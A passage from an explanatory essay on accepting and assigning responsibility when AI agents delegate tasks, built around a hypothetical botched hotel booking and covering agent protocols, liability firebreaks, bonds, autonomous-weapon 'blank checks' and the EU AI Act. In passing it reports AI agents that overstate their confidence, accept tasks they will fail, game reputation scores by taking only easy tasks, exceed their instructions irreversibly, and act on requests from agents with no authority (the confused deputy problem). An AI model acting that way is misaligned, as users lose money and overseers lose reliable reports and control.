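A's company and B's company could supply the missing rule by signing a contract in advance. The contract could say that B accepts a task, within the stated limits, by presenting a token, and that B's company refunds any booking with the wrong dates. Presenting the token would then count as acceptance because a person at B's company had agreed that it would. The token would only have to show which task B had taken on and when.

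The sceptic's argument works for companies that deal with each other regularly and have such a contract. It fails when A finds B through a directory and uses it for the first time seconds later. A record with one signature also gives A's company no early warning of a refusal, because an agent that declines the task leaves the token unused.

### The cost of the extra step

An ordinary computer can make the type of signature HDP uses in well under a millisecond. Sending the terms to B's company and getting a signed answer takes longer, though usually a fraction of a second. If Ana's trip involved ten delegations one after another and each answer took 0.2 seconds, the acceptances would add two seconds. Signatures can also cover many delegations at once. In KERI, a single entry in the delegator's log can approve a list of delegates.

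The acceptance step also makes delegation less reliable, because B's company has to be reachable when A asks. Dalugoda designed HDP to work without network calls and contrasts it with a rival protocol in which agents consult a central registry before every action and can't safely act if the registry is down. An acceptance step is less demanding, because B's system has to answer only once per task, when A needs it to be working anyway.

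Waiting for a person takes much longer. When the server in Liu and colleagues' draft asks Ana to approve B, by default A may check for her answer only every five seconds, so even a quick reply could take longer than ten acceptances by machine. If she is on a plane, A will wait for hours and the room may be gone. The server may skip the question if Ana has given a standing permission that covers the case, but it should log that it did. *Provable Authority* also reserves human approval for exceptions. An agent may pay on its own within its limits, but a new payee or a larger sum requires a person to approve the exact transaction with a biometric check.

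These waits all concern consent on the delegator's side. Requiring a person to accept on the delegate's side would also take staff time. If B's company handles a thousand bookings a day and an employee spends two minutes on each before accepting it, that adds up to about 33 hours of work every day. The company would soon write a program to sign instead. Signing would then take almost no staff time, but the signatures would show very little if the program signed everything it received.

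B's company could make the program more selective, so that it signs only if the offer states both dates in full, the dates overlap with the conference and the price limit is realistic for the city. A person would set those rules once and the program would apply them to every offer, just as one authorisation for a type of car covers all its lane changes. A rule about dates could well have saved Ana's booking, if A had passed on the conference dates. The company's employee could then spend the two minutes only on offers that fail a rule, or on a group booking worth $40,000.

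## AI agents that can refuse a task or take on liability

The signing program at B's company turns down offers with missing dates or an unrealistic price, so it is a simple agent that can refuse work. Computer scientists designed agents that could bid for, accept or decline tasks long before language models existed, and current protocols inherit much of that design. These protocols deal fairly well with whether B will attempt the booking, but hardly at all with who pays if B books the wrong week. A 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind tries to cover liability as well.

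### Bids, agreements and rejections

In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, an agent with work to hand out announces the task. Other agents bid according to their capabilities and the first agent picks a bidder, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* summarises it. B would declare itself willing before A chose it, as in KERI, where B applies and A approves. An agent can refuse by not bidding. A then can't tell whether B refused or was switched off, but this matters little as long as another agent bids.

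Some delegation happens without an offer or an answer. In Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's 1998 theory of delegation between software agents, the strictest form is delegation by explicit agreement. In the weakest form, one agent just builds its plan around something it expects another to do, and the other agent may not know that anyone is relying on it.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry association, turned explicit agreement into a standard message. FIPA (2002) defines "agree" as follows:

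$$\langle i, \text{agree}(j, \langle i, act \rangle, \varphi) \rangle \equiv \langle i, \text{inform}(j, I_i\,\text{Done}(\langle i, act \rangle, \varphi)) \rangle$$

Under the standard, when agent *i* agrees with agent *j* to perform an action once condition φ is true, *i* is only informing *j* that it intends to do so. The standard also requires *i* to believe what it reports.

The condition is the useful part because it might have saved Ana's booking. B could have agreed to book the room only once A had confirmed both dates, so A would have had to send the dates before B did anything.

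In FIPA's request protocol, the agent that receives a request can accept or refuse it. If it accepts, it later reports failure or completion. It sends the "agree" message only when notification is necessary, so for a quick job A might receive no message until the result arrives. An agent that refuses explains why, according to the lecture notes *ACL & Protocols*. If B refuses because $700 is too little for that city, A can raise the limit or try another town.

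The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a current standard for the same kind of exchange. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains, the protocol assumes that A can't see B's tools, memory or plans. A sees only a public description of B, called an agent card, and the states that its task passes through. Version 1.0 has nine of these:

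- two active states, submitted and working
- two interrupted states, in which the task waits for more input or for authentication
- four final states: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected
- one placeholder for an unspecified state

None of the nine is called "accepted". "Submitted" only acknowledges that the task exists, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, and "working" means that the agent is processing it. A therefore has to infer B's acceptance from B having started, which is again acceptance by conduct. By default, A may not even learn that B has started, because A's request normally stays open until the task ends or B needs something. A developer can change this with one setting.

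Refusal does have its own state. An agent may reject a task when it is created or, in Google Cloud's definition, later, once the agent has determined that it can't or won't proceed. A therefore can't assume after an hour of silence that B won't refuse. A rejection is also final. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it an error to send another message to a rejected task, so A would have to open a new task to offer a higher price. B would do better to ask for more input, which keeps the task open while A answers.

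### Doing the job and answering for it

An agreement in FIPA's sense would not have helped Ana. B agreed to book a room, intended to book one, and did. It broke no undertaking by choosing the wrong week, because it had undertaken only to act. A2A would record the task as completed, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that the protocol does not check such reports.

A promise to answer for the result applies after the job has gone wrong, so it needs terms that an agreement to do the job can leave out, such as which failures count, who pays, the maximum amount and when the promise expires. The same paper finds no built-in way in A2A for agents to agree on scope, cost and liability before they commit.

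The agent card comes closest. It lists an agent's skills, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", and it can carry a digital signature. B's company might sign a statement that B is probably good at booking hotels, which is advertising rather than a guarantee. A card can also declare a protocol extension and make it compulsory for anyone using the agent. B's company could publish refund terms that way, and a marketplace could require every hotel agent to use the same terms.

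Among other additions, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that A state in advance what evidence it will need to treat the task as done, and that B check that it can produce that evidence before accepting. For a hotel booking, this might be a confirmation signed by the hotel that shows both dates. If B can't supply one, it has to decline. This is a more reliable ground for refusal than B's reported confidence, because whether B has a way to get the document is a yes-or-no question.

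The contract should also protect the delegate. B's company would receive compensation if A cancelled halfway, and could renegotiate after an unforeseen event. Without such terms, careful companies would have little reason to accept, and A would be left with careless ones.

### Liability firebreaks

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero, is most concerned about long chains of the form X → A → B → C → … → Y, where X is the human user, A is the user's assistant and Y is the agent that finally acts. The further Y is from X, the greater the risk of an "accountability vacuum", because X can't reasonably be expected to audit an agent several steps away. The agents in between may not catch mistakes either. Each tends to carry out whatever its safety rules allow, so a small misunderstanding at A can pass through B and C unquestioned.

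Their remedy is the liability firebreak, a stopping point that the contracts fix in advance. An agent that reaches one must do one of two things:

- assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the other agents' failures
- halt, and ask the human for an updated transfer of authority

The system must also keep an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom.

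They call the assumed liability "non-transitive", although elsewhere they describe responsibility in chains as transitive, with A holding B liable for a loss that C caused and B then claiming against C. The two statements are consistent if "non-transitive" describes only the user's side. On that reading, A's company can't tell Ana to complain to B's company instead, but it may still recover the money from B's company.

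The proposal is brief and nobody has tried it out. It calls for stricter firebreaks where a task is hard to undo, but doesn't set how many links may pass before one. On Ana's trip, B could search for rooms and compare prices freely, and the firebreak would come just before it paid for a room that she could not cancel. If B chose a refundable room, it might not need a firebreak.

An agent that assumes liability may become liable for the work of agents it doesn't know about. B might hand the payment to a third agent, C, and prefer not to tell A, because a supplier's name can be a trade secret. A's company would still be liable for C. To make this risk manageable, the paper proposes that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work, so that A can check how well B supervises. A's company could also forbid B to delegate, but Karp's objection applies, since B could still pass on C's requests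 as its own.

The request to the human is the weaker half of the proposal. If A stops to ask and Ana approves B, she has extended A's authority, but nobody has yet assumed liability for what B does. She may be worse off, because A's company can point out that she chose to go ahead. The request would work better if it came with terms. A could tell her that B's company refunds the room price if B gets the dates wrong, that nobody covers any other loss, and that she can decline.

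### Who pays Ana's $1,500

B books a non-refundable room for $700 for the wrong week. Ana finds out at the hotel desk. The only room left in town for the conference nights costs $1,500 in total, and she takes it. She has spent $2,200 on a stay that should have cost $700, so she is $1,500 worse off.

Her spending limits didn't prevent this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that a payment mandate could help build a firebreak, because it caps the loss an agent can cause with the money it receives. The cap limits what B spends, which was exactly $700, but not the consequences of a bad purchase, which here cost Ana more than twice that.

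In the first, second and fourth cases below, B's company has promised to refund A's company only the price of a room booked for the wrong dates.

| What happened at the firebreak | Who pays Ana | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| A's company assumed full liability and can pay | A's company pays $1,500 and recovers $700 from B's company | Nothing |
| A stopped, and Ana approved B without further terms | A's company, if it passes on the $700 refund | $800 |
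| There was no firebreak, and B's company promised nothing | Nobody, unless A's terms or the general law give her a claim | Up to $1,500 |
| A's company assumed full liability, then went bankrupt and paid its creditors 10 cents on the dollar | The bankrupt company's estate pays $150 | $1,350 |

In the first case, A's company loses $800 because it promised Ana more than B's company promised it. A sensible company would either limit its promise to Ana or look for a hotel agent that offers better terms, and it could also charge for the risk. If B gets one booking in fifty wrong and each error costs $1,500, the promise costs A's company an average of $30 per booking, less whatever it recovers.

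The last case is the most worrying because everyone has followed the rules. A reached the firebreak and assumed liability, and the record proves it. But A's company is bankrupt, and Ana is only one of its many creditors. The $700 that B's company owes goes to those creditors as a group, because B's company made its promise to A's company, not to Ana.

It would be worse still if no company were responsible for A. Whether an AI system can itself bear responsibility is a separate question, but even if A could, it would have no money to pay Ana's claim.

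*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a bond as a partial answer. Before starting, B places money in escrow, where neither side can touch it. The task counts as successful unless A objects within a set period and puts up a matching sum. If the dispute can't be settled automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. If B goes bankrupt, the bond protects A better than a promise would, because the money is already set aside.

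The size and timing of the bond both matter. In the paper's example bid, an agent offers a 50-cent bond on a job it expects to cost $5. The same proportion on a $700 room would be $70, less than 5 per cent of Ana's loss. A $1,500 bond would cover her loss, but locking it up for two months at an annual interest rate of 5 per cent would cost B's company about $12 per booking, which may be more than the company earns from the booking.

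The period for objections would also have to last until Ana reached the hotel. If it closed a week after the booking, B would get its bond back long before anyone noticed the wrong dates. In the paper, problems discovered late lower the agent's reputation score, which is fair to B's future customers but doesn't compensate Ana.

Many claims may also arrive at once. If A's software misreads dates written in the European order, it might spoil a thousand trips in a month, and A's company would owe $1.5 million. A company that could easily have paid Ana might not survive that. Insurers normally rely on losses being independent, but agents that run on the same few models are likely to make the same mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns about this kind of shared failure, but it doesn't connect the warning to the firebreak, where shared failures do the most damage.

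Somebody therefore needs to check an operator's finances before its promise counts, as British law requires for the company behind a self-driving car. Who could do this depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent. If A and B belonged to the same company, Ana could complain to it directly, and a firebreak between the agents would change little. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and whoever runs a marketplace could require insurance as a condition of entry. The third is the open internet, where Ana would most need a bond or an insurer's certificate but would be least likely to get one, because there is no central authority to require it.

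### What an agent's yes is worth

Luis's yes was useful to Denise because he could judge whether he was able to give the injection and was free to say no. An AI agent may lack both that judgment and that freedom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because training has made them eager to please, and that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. A model's safety filters don't help, because they screen for harmful requests and a hotel booking is harmless. Reid and colleagues also list frequent misstatements of confidence among the weaknesses of language models, and add that such weaknesses are still hard to characterise scientifically.

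The value of an acceptance can be worked out from three numbers. One is the agent's chance of success before anyone asks it. The others are how often it accepts tasks that it would complete and how often it accepts tasks that it would fail. As an illustration, take an agent that would complete 80 per cent of the bookings people offer it. It accepts 95 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the ones it would fail. Its chance of success, once it has accepted, is

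$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepts}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.76}{0.94} \approx 0.81$$

Asking the agent raises the estimate from 80 to about 81 per cent. The table compares this agent with a more selective one that is equally skilled but accepts only 20 per cent of the bookings it would fail.

| Out of 100 bookings | Accepts 90% of those it would fail | Accepts 20% of those it would fail |
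|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 94 | 80 |
| Accepted, then failed | 18 | 4 |
| Refused | 6 | 20 |
| Refused, though it would have succeeded | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of success after acceptance | 81% | 95% |

The less selective agent's refusals are not much use either. It would have completed four of the six bookings it turned down, so A would often do better to ask it again. A should believe the selective agent's refusals, because that agent would have failed 16 of the 20 bookings it turned down.

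An operator normally sees only how the accepted tasks turned out. To measure these rates, a tester has to find out whether the refusals were sensible by making the agent attempt the refused tasks too, preferably in a simulation where mistakes do no harm. Otherwise an agent can look excellent by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, a problem that *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises for reputation scores.

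Liability can make an acceptance more informative, because it gives the company behind the agent a reason to be selective. Let the company earn a fee *f* for each booking and owe *L* for each failure, and let *p* be the chance of success. Accepting is worthwhile only if the fee exceeds the expected loss:

$$f > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{f}{L}$$

With a fee of $30 and a liability of $1,500, the company should accept only if the chance of success is above 98 per cent. A would then learn far more from the company's acceptance than from the model's self-assessment. The company can check how often B has got similar bookings right instead of relying on that self-assessment.

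This assumes that the company can pay. If it has only $150 to lose, the threshold drops to 80 per cent. A company with no money or reputation to lose should accept every task it is offered, and its promise to Ana would be worthless. Checking the company's finances therefore helps Ana judge both whether it can pay and whether she can rely on its acceptance.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the company may misjudge *p* and accept too many tasks, then learn from having to pay for the failures. It also leaves out the possibility that a company liable for every failure may become too cautious, leaving Ana with no one willing to book an unusual trip. Lowering the liability, for example to the price of the room, would reduce that problem but leave her with more of the risk.

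### Requests from agents with no authority

An agent can also be too willing if it accepts a request that another agent had no right to make. For example, agent D might ask B to book a room at Ana's expense, although neither Ana nor A has delegated anything to D. B may be competent, well insured and sincere in accepting, but it would be spending money that D had no power to commit.

Security specialists have long called a version of this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without the necessary permissions gets a program that has them to act on their behalf. If B had standing access to Ana's card, her bank would see a valid credential and pay. The bank could tell from the credential that B may use the card, but not whether D was entitled to ask.

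Requiring B to accept does not prevent this, and may make it harder to spot, because a record with a task, a price limit and two signatures looks complete. Only someone who traced D's authority back towards Ana would notice that a link was missing. As with Tom's early payment in New York, the obvious party to hold responsible is the one that claimed the authority. Here that is D's company, which might be hard to find.

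A liability firebreak wouldn't clearly cover the loss either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a firebreak as an agent assuming liability for what happens further down the chain, but D's request came from above. A contract could place the risk on B's company, on the grounds that B was the last party able to check. This seems reasonable if B could have checked easily, but harsh if D's credentials were good forgeries.

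Tighter permissions would leave less to B's judgement. The same paper recommends that an agent pass on only the authority that the task needs, and that access to sensitive systems end when the task does. Separate rules would limit which permissions an agent may grant to others. B would then have no standing access to Ana's card. A would give B permission to spend $700 when it assigned the job, and that permission would end once the room was booked. If D asked B for a room, the request would come with no permission to spend, so B couldn't pay even if it had agreed to.

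B should still check who is asking and on whose behalf, using a signed delegation record such as those HDP or the OAuth draft provides. An A2A task can wait for authentication, but D could prove its identity and still have no authority from Ana. *Intelligent AI Delegation* expects agents to ask for clarification when a request is doubtful and to reject it where appropriate. If B rejects D's request, it should keep a record and tell A, because D may try another hotel agent next. A can then warn Ana or cancel the permissions D is trying to use.

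## Who can accept responsibility for what an AI agent does

B's agreement to book Ana's room helps A predict whether B will succeed. If the same agreement made B responsible for the result, nobody would have to find a company willing to sign for it. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that a program can't accept responsibility because it can't oppose being switched on.

### The start button argument

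Vincenzo Calderonio, a researcher in legal informatics, imagines a fully automated factory where a human presses a start button and robots build a car. One day a part is missing, so the robots redesign the car and finish it with a component that nobody planned. Calderonio argues that they did this because their program made them adaptable from the start, not because they decided to. They could stop only when they had built the car or failed. Even a factory that could make any product would need someone to press the button and name the product. Calderonio contrasts the robots with a person who hears an alarm clock and can still stay in bed.

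His argument about delegation runs as follows:

1. Delegating a function transfers a power and the responsibility for using it, and normally involves some acceptance by the delegate.
2. A program runs because someone activates it, and it can't oppose the activation.
3. A delegate that can't oppose a delegation can't accept it either.
4. Giving a task to a program is therefore a one-sided act, closer to activating a machine than to delegating.
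5. No responsibility has passed to the program, so the human who pressed the button has all of it.

The third step is the most convincing. Calderonio points out that even a human delegate takes on no responsibility if the delegator forced the task on him.

The first step is too simple. Two of the works Calderonio cites for it concern Italian workplace safety, where an employer may delegate safety duties to a manager. Article 16 of Legislative Decree 81 of 2008 requires the manager to accept in writing, but the employer must still supervise and so keeps some responsibility, as Denise does for Walter's care.

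The fifth step has a bigger problem, because the factory has only one human outside it and Ana's trip has several. Ana switched A on, A called B, and B's company had put B online. Calderonio blames the person at the button because nothing would have happened without her. That is equally true of Ana and B's company, and it would be odd if Ana had to answer for B's confusion about dates. At most, the argument shows that some human is responsible.

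Calderonio also argues that the person who starts an AI system does so knowing it may do something unexpected, in reply to Matthias, who thought it unjust to blame people for what they could not predict. Blycha and colleagues find the same reasoning in negligence law, which requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable but not the exact course of events. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and done things nobody could undo, so a company that deploys one can hardly call the next such incident a surprise. Calderonio is less sure about harm that appears months or years later, which he thinks fits poorly with the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

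### Models that decline tasks

Current AI models turn down some requests. A model may refuse to help with fraud, and B can return a booking task as rejected. This looks like a counterexample to the second step.

Calderonio considers a simpler version, in which a programmer adds an "if" clause that makes the program disregard some instructions. He replies that the program is still just executing code when it refuses, and that the will opposing the user is the programmer's. This reply fits language models less well, because nobody writes a rule for each refusal. Developers train a model on examples and feedback, and it then declines requests they never thought of. Calderonio could trace those refusals back to the training, but Luis also learned caution on a training course, and his refusals are still his own. To keep the distinction, Calderonio has to rely on his suggestion that only living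 beings can truly act, which many philosophers would dispute.

Ana doesn't need to settle that dispute. For her purposes, a delegate can accept responsibility if it can understand the terms, refuse them, and bear the consequences of breaking them.

| Delegate | Understands the terms? | Can refuse? | Can bear the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis | Yes, and Denise can check | Yes, with some protection from reprisals | Yes, he can lose his registration |
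| B, the AI agent | Often, but not reliably | Yes, as far as its developer and operator allow | No |
| B's company | Yes, if someone there reads them | Yes | Yes, up to its assets and insurance |

A can test B's understanding by asking it to restate the dates and the price, as an incoming doctor restates the patient handoff under I-PASS. B's freedom to refuse is less secure, because its operator can rewrite its instructions overnight or replace it with a more compliant model.

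B fails the last test because it owns nothing. It can't pay Ana $1,500, and deleting it wouldn't get her money back. Eggert's *Autonomised harming* describes artificial agents as having no rights or duties. A legislature could change that by giving B legal personality and requiring it to hold a fund. B could then owe a debt, but Ana would depend on a person or company being willing to supply the money.

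### Contracts made by software

Software can't bear the consequences of an acceptance, but it can produce one that binds someone who can. American law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a program can't be an agent or a principal because it can't hold rights or owe duties, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

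Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, two parties may form a contract through the interaction of their "electronic agents", even if no individual was aware of what the agents did or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If A offers $700 for a room and B agrees, the people or firms using A and B may therefore have a contract.

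Other law, not Section 14, determines the terms of the contract. B's message that it is "working" on a task contains no promise of a refund, and the statute doesn't add one. The statute also doesn't settle whether Ana or A's company is the party using A. It applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which their conduct can show.

It can be hard to establish what a party knew when its software made a contract. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of the trader B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In 2020 the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, the majority looked mainly at what its programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. That approach works for a program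 that follows fixed rules, but no programmer knows in advance what terms a language model will negotiate. Blycha and colleagues rely on the case to argue that it remains unresolved how such conduct should be attributed.

A company may also be responsible for its software's mistakes when no contract covers them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of booking. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

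A small-claims tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's errors, even though the airline had never agreed to answer for them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would help Ana if A had told her that the room was refundable. It would help her less against B's company, which told her nothing.

Companies still regard the law as uncertain. Blycha and colleagues quote the AI developer Anthropic, which told investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions could bind the user or the company deploying it. Some banks have begun blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised, or deciding who is liable. A signed acceptance from the agent's operator would be useful to such a bank, whatever a court might later decide.

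### A blank check for an autonomous weapon

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes that a human accept responsibility before the machine acts. It starts from a case by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who are clearly surrendering. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer, and punishing a programmer or commander would be unfair because neither chose the attack. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

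Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens reply that Sparrow overlooked a person who agrees in advance to take responsibility. A general or president could give what they call a "blank check" and accept blame for whatever the weapon does, as a condition of holding the office. She would also receive the praise if the weapon behaved well. Her agreement would link her to the attack, even though she didn't cause it in the usual sense. They compare her to a ship's captain, who answers for her officers because she accepted the post on those terms.

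The person who signs to accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon has to be well informed and free to refuse. If someone forces her to sign, that person should be responsible instead. If nobody will sign, the weapon stays in storage. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse such weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. If every officer refused, that might be enough to stop development.

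Following the rule harms civilians if the weapon would have spared them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that a commander who declines AI in such a case accepts avoidable harm to keep her conscience clear. This is a fair objection to the idea that keeping the weapon in storage is the safe option. But it depends on good evidence that the weapon is better than soldiers at distinguishing civilians from combatants, and a commander with that evidence would have less reason to refuse.

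Acceptance of responsibility could also be limited in scope. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, proposes tying each level of autonomy to a system's certified capabilities and to a mapped area for a fixed time. A commander who signed for one type of drone in one valley until Friday would know much more about what she was accepting than one who signed for everything.

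### Blame without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that genuine blame requires fault. Suppose the general tested the weapon thoroughly and had good reason to trust it, but it still attacked the surrendering soldiers. People may be horrified, but on Kiener's view they can't fittingly blame her, even though she signed to accept blame. If she had skipped the tests, they could blame her for that even if she hadn't signed, so the signature seems to make no difference in either case.

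*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot Harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) answers that indirect fault is enough. The weapon could not have acted unless the general vouched for it, and she knew that it might do harm, though she couldn't know that it would. This answer works against a reckless general but is less persuasive against a careful one, because people often take justified risks and don't deserve punishment when those risks turn out badly. The signature does provide evidence that she was told about the risk, so she can't later deny it.

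The objection is much weaker where only money is at stake, because a company can pay for a loss without being to blame for it. B's company could promise Ana a refund, much as parents vouch for a grown child's mortgage in one of Champagne and Tonkens's examples. Champagne and Tonkens doubt, as most people would, that compensation alone would do justice to the victims of a killing, but Ana only wants her money back for a wasted hotel room.

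They also share Sparrow's premise that someone must be responsible for every act in war, which is open to question. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points out that when a human soldier kills civilians by mistake, the law often treats it as an accident for which nobody is criminally liable. He concludes that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the gaps left by human soldiers and by autonomous weapons are hard to compare cleanly. If Heller is right, a blank check would hold a general to a stricter standard for a machine's mistakes than for her troops' mistakes.

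### Willing signatories and crumple zones

A second worry is that the signatory becomes a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

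In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Vasquez was at fault, since her job was to watch the road, but Uber had chosen to disable the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

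To show that their proposal differs from scapegoating, Champagne and Tonkens sort the ways of making a human answer for a robot by who starts the process and when:

| Who starts it | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person who will answer | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people | Framing | Scapegoat |

They add a fifth option, pretending that the robot itself can be blamed, and compare it to a medieval trial. In 1386 the people of Falaise, in France, dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. This may have satisfied the crowd, but the pig's owner went unpunished.

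They prefer the blank check because the person chose it while she could still prevent the harm by not activating the robot. She therefore has a reason to keep testing. They answer the complaint that useful robots would sit in storage while everyone hesitated by saying that less autonomous machines could do most of the same work.

Champagne and Tonkens's later version weakens one of their original safeguards. In 2013 they required the signatory to be someone of high military or political standing, such as a president, but by 2023 it could be whoever activated the robot. A delivery company could then require each night-shift worker to accept responsibility before activating a robot. Champagne and Tonkens reject coerced signatures, but they accept that taking a job can mean taking on clearly defined responsibilities, including responsibility for harm a robot causes. A worker who needs the job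 falls somewhere between these cases, and her position would be much like Vasquez's, except that the company would have her signature.

Seniority is a rough safeguard, but senior people usually have the power to cancel a deployment and the staff to examine it. A junior signatory's acceptance would be fair only if she had both. The company should also remain liable after she signs, so that it gains nothing by choosing someone expendable.

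### Taking responsibility after the harm

Kiener agrees with Champagne and Tonkens that a person can become responsible by declaring it. Philosophers call this a normative power, an ability to change people's duties by saying so, as when someone makes a promise. But Kiener limits the responsibility to answerability, which means owing the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, without being open to punishment. He also thinks people can accept it after the harm, if they had a part in developing or using the system. Kiener (2025) develops the idea in a book as "strict moral answerability".

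Champagne and Tonkens reject the idea of accepting responsibility after the event. The philosopher David Enoch had argued that a parent should take responsibility for a teenage son's crime even if her parenting was not to blame. They object that a robot, unlike the son, has no obvious person to take responsibility, and nobody may volunteer. That worry is fair for a battlefield with dozens of contractors, but B's operator is named on the invoice. If the operator tells Ana what went wrong with the dates and apologises, it has given her something of value, even though it promised nothing beforehand.

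Acceptance after the harm comes too late to be a condition of B's authority. Ana can't use it to choose between hotel agents, and a duty that B's company may never take on gives the company no reason to check its software. A rule that delays authority until acceptance needs a promise made in advance, of the kind Champagne and Tonkens describe, even if Kiener is right that the promise shouldn't extend to blame.

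Kiener now doubts that the main problem is a gap and, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues for "responsibility abundance". In Ana's case, A's company chose B, B's company ran it and a developer trained the model, so each may be partly responsible. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, similarly argues that a commander has enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for the harm it does. On either view, someone can be responsible without an acceptance. An acceptance would help Ana by naming the company that deals with her complaint first, while the companies settle how to divide responsibility between themselves.

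### Responsibility that follows the role

The rival approach assigns responsibility to whoever has a certain role or profits from the activity, whether or not they agree. According to *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, militaries often say that responsibility always rests with those in command, whether a human or a machine executed the order. Under this approach, a general would answer for the weapon because of her position, and the blank check would only confirm her responsibility in writing.

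Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) takes this approach with "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system in their professional work. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications, for example, must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
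- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider if it seems to present a risk
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell the applicants that it is using the system

The employer takes on these duties by using the system. They were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

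Article 26 doesn't require the overseer's consent, whereas Britain's automated vehicles law forbids rules that would let a company nominate an individual without her agreement. Article 26 instead protects the overseer by requiring that she have real authority and support. If her employer met that requirement properly, she would be less likely to be blamed for failures she had little control over, though it would still be sensible to get her agreement.

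None of this helps Ana, because booking a hotel is not a high-risk use and the article imposes duties on deployers without giving victims a right to compensation. The EU's new *Product Liability Directive* (2024) lets victims claim compensation from the makers of defective software without proving fault, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, not the extra cost of a more expensive hotel room.

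The strongest reason for a role-based rule is that it covers people who would never sign. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A company can't require acceptance before an agent starts if it doesn't know about the agent. Under a role-based rule, the company would still be responsible for the harm, so it would have a reason to find out which agents its staff were using. Another argument is that those who profit should pay. A's company earns a fee on every trip and can spread the cost of one bad booking over thousands of customers, which Ana can't do.

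Strict liability, which applies without fault, may still deter useful services. Blycha and colleagues call its extension to deployers an open question and warn that companies need a practical way to manage and insure the risk. It can also be hard to tell which company holds a role when several supply parts of the same service. An acceptance that names one of them avoids that problem.

### A contract before the agent acts

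The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues propose, combines a fixed link to a responsible party with terms that the parties have agreed. Applied to Ana's trip, it would work roughly like this:

1. An independent public registry lists A and B and ties each of them to at least one identified person or company.
2. A's company and B's company agree on a contract that both people and computers can read. A cryptographic link attaches it to the registered agents.
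3. When A contacts B, each agent presents a "legal envelope", a signed package that shows what authority it has and under which contract.
4. Before B pays the hotel, a program called the "legal interlock" checks the payment against the contract and blocks it if the terms don't allow it.
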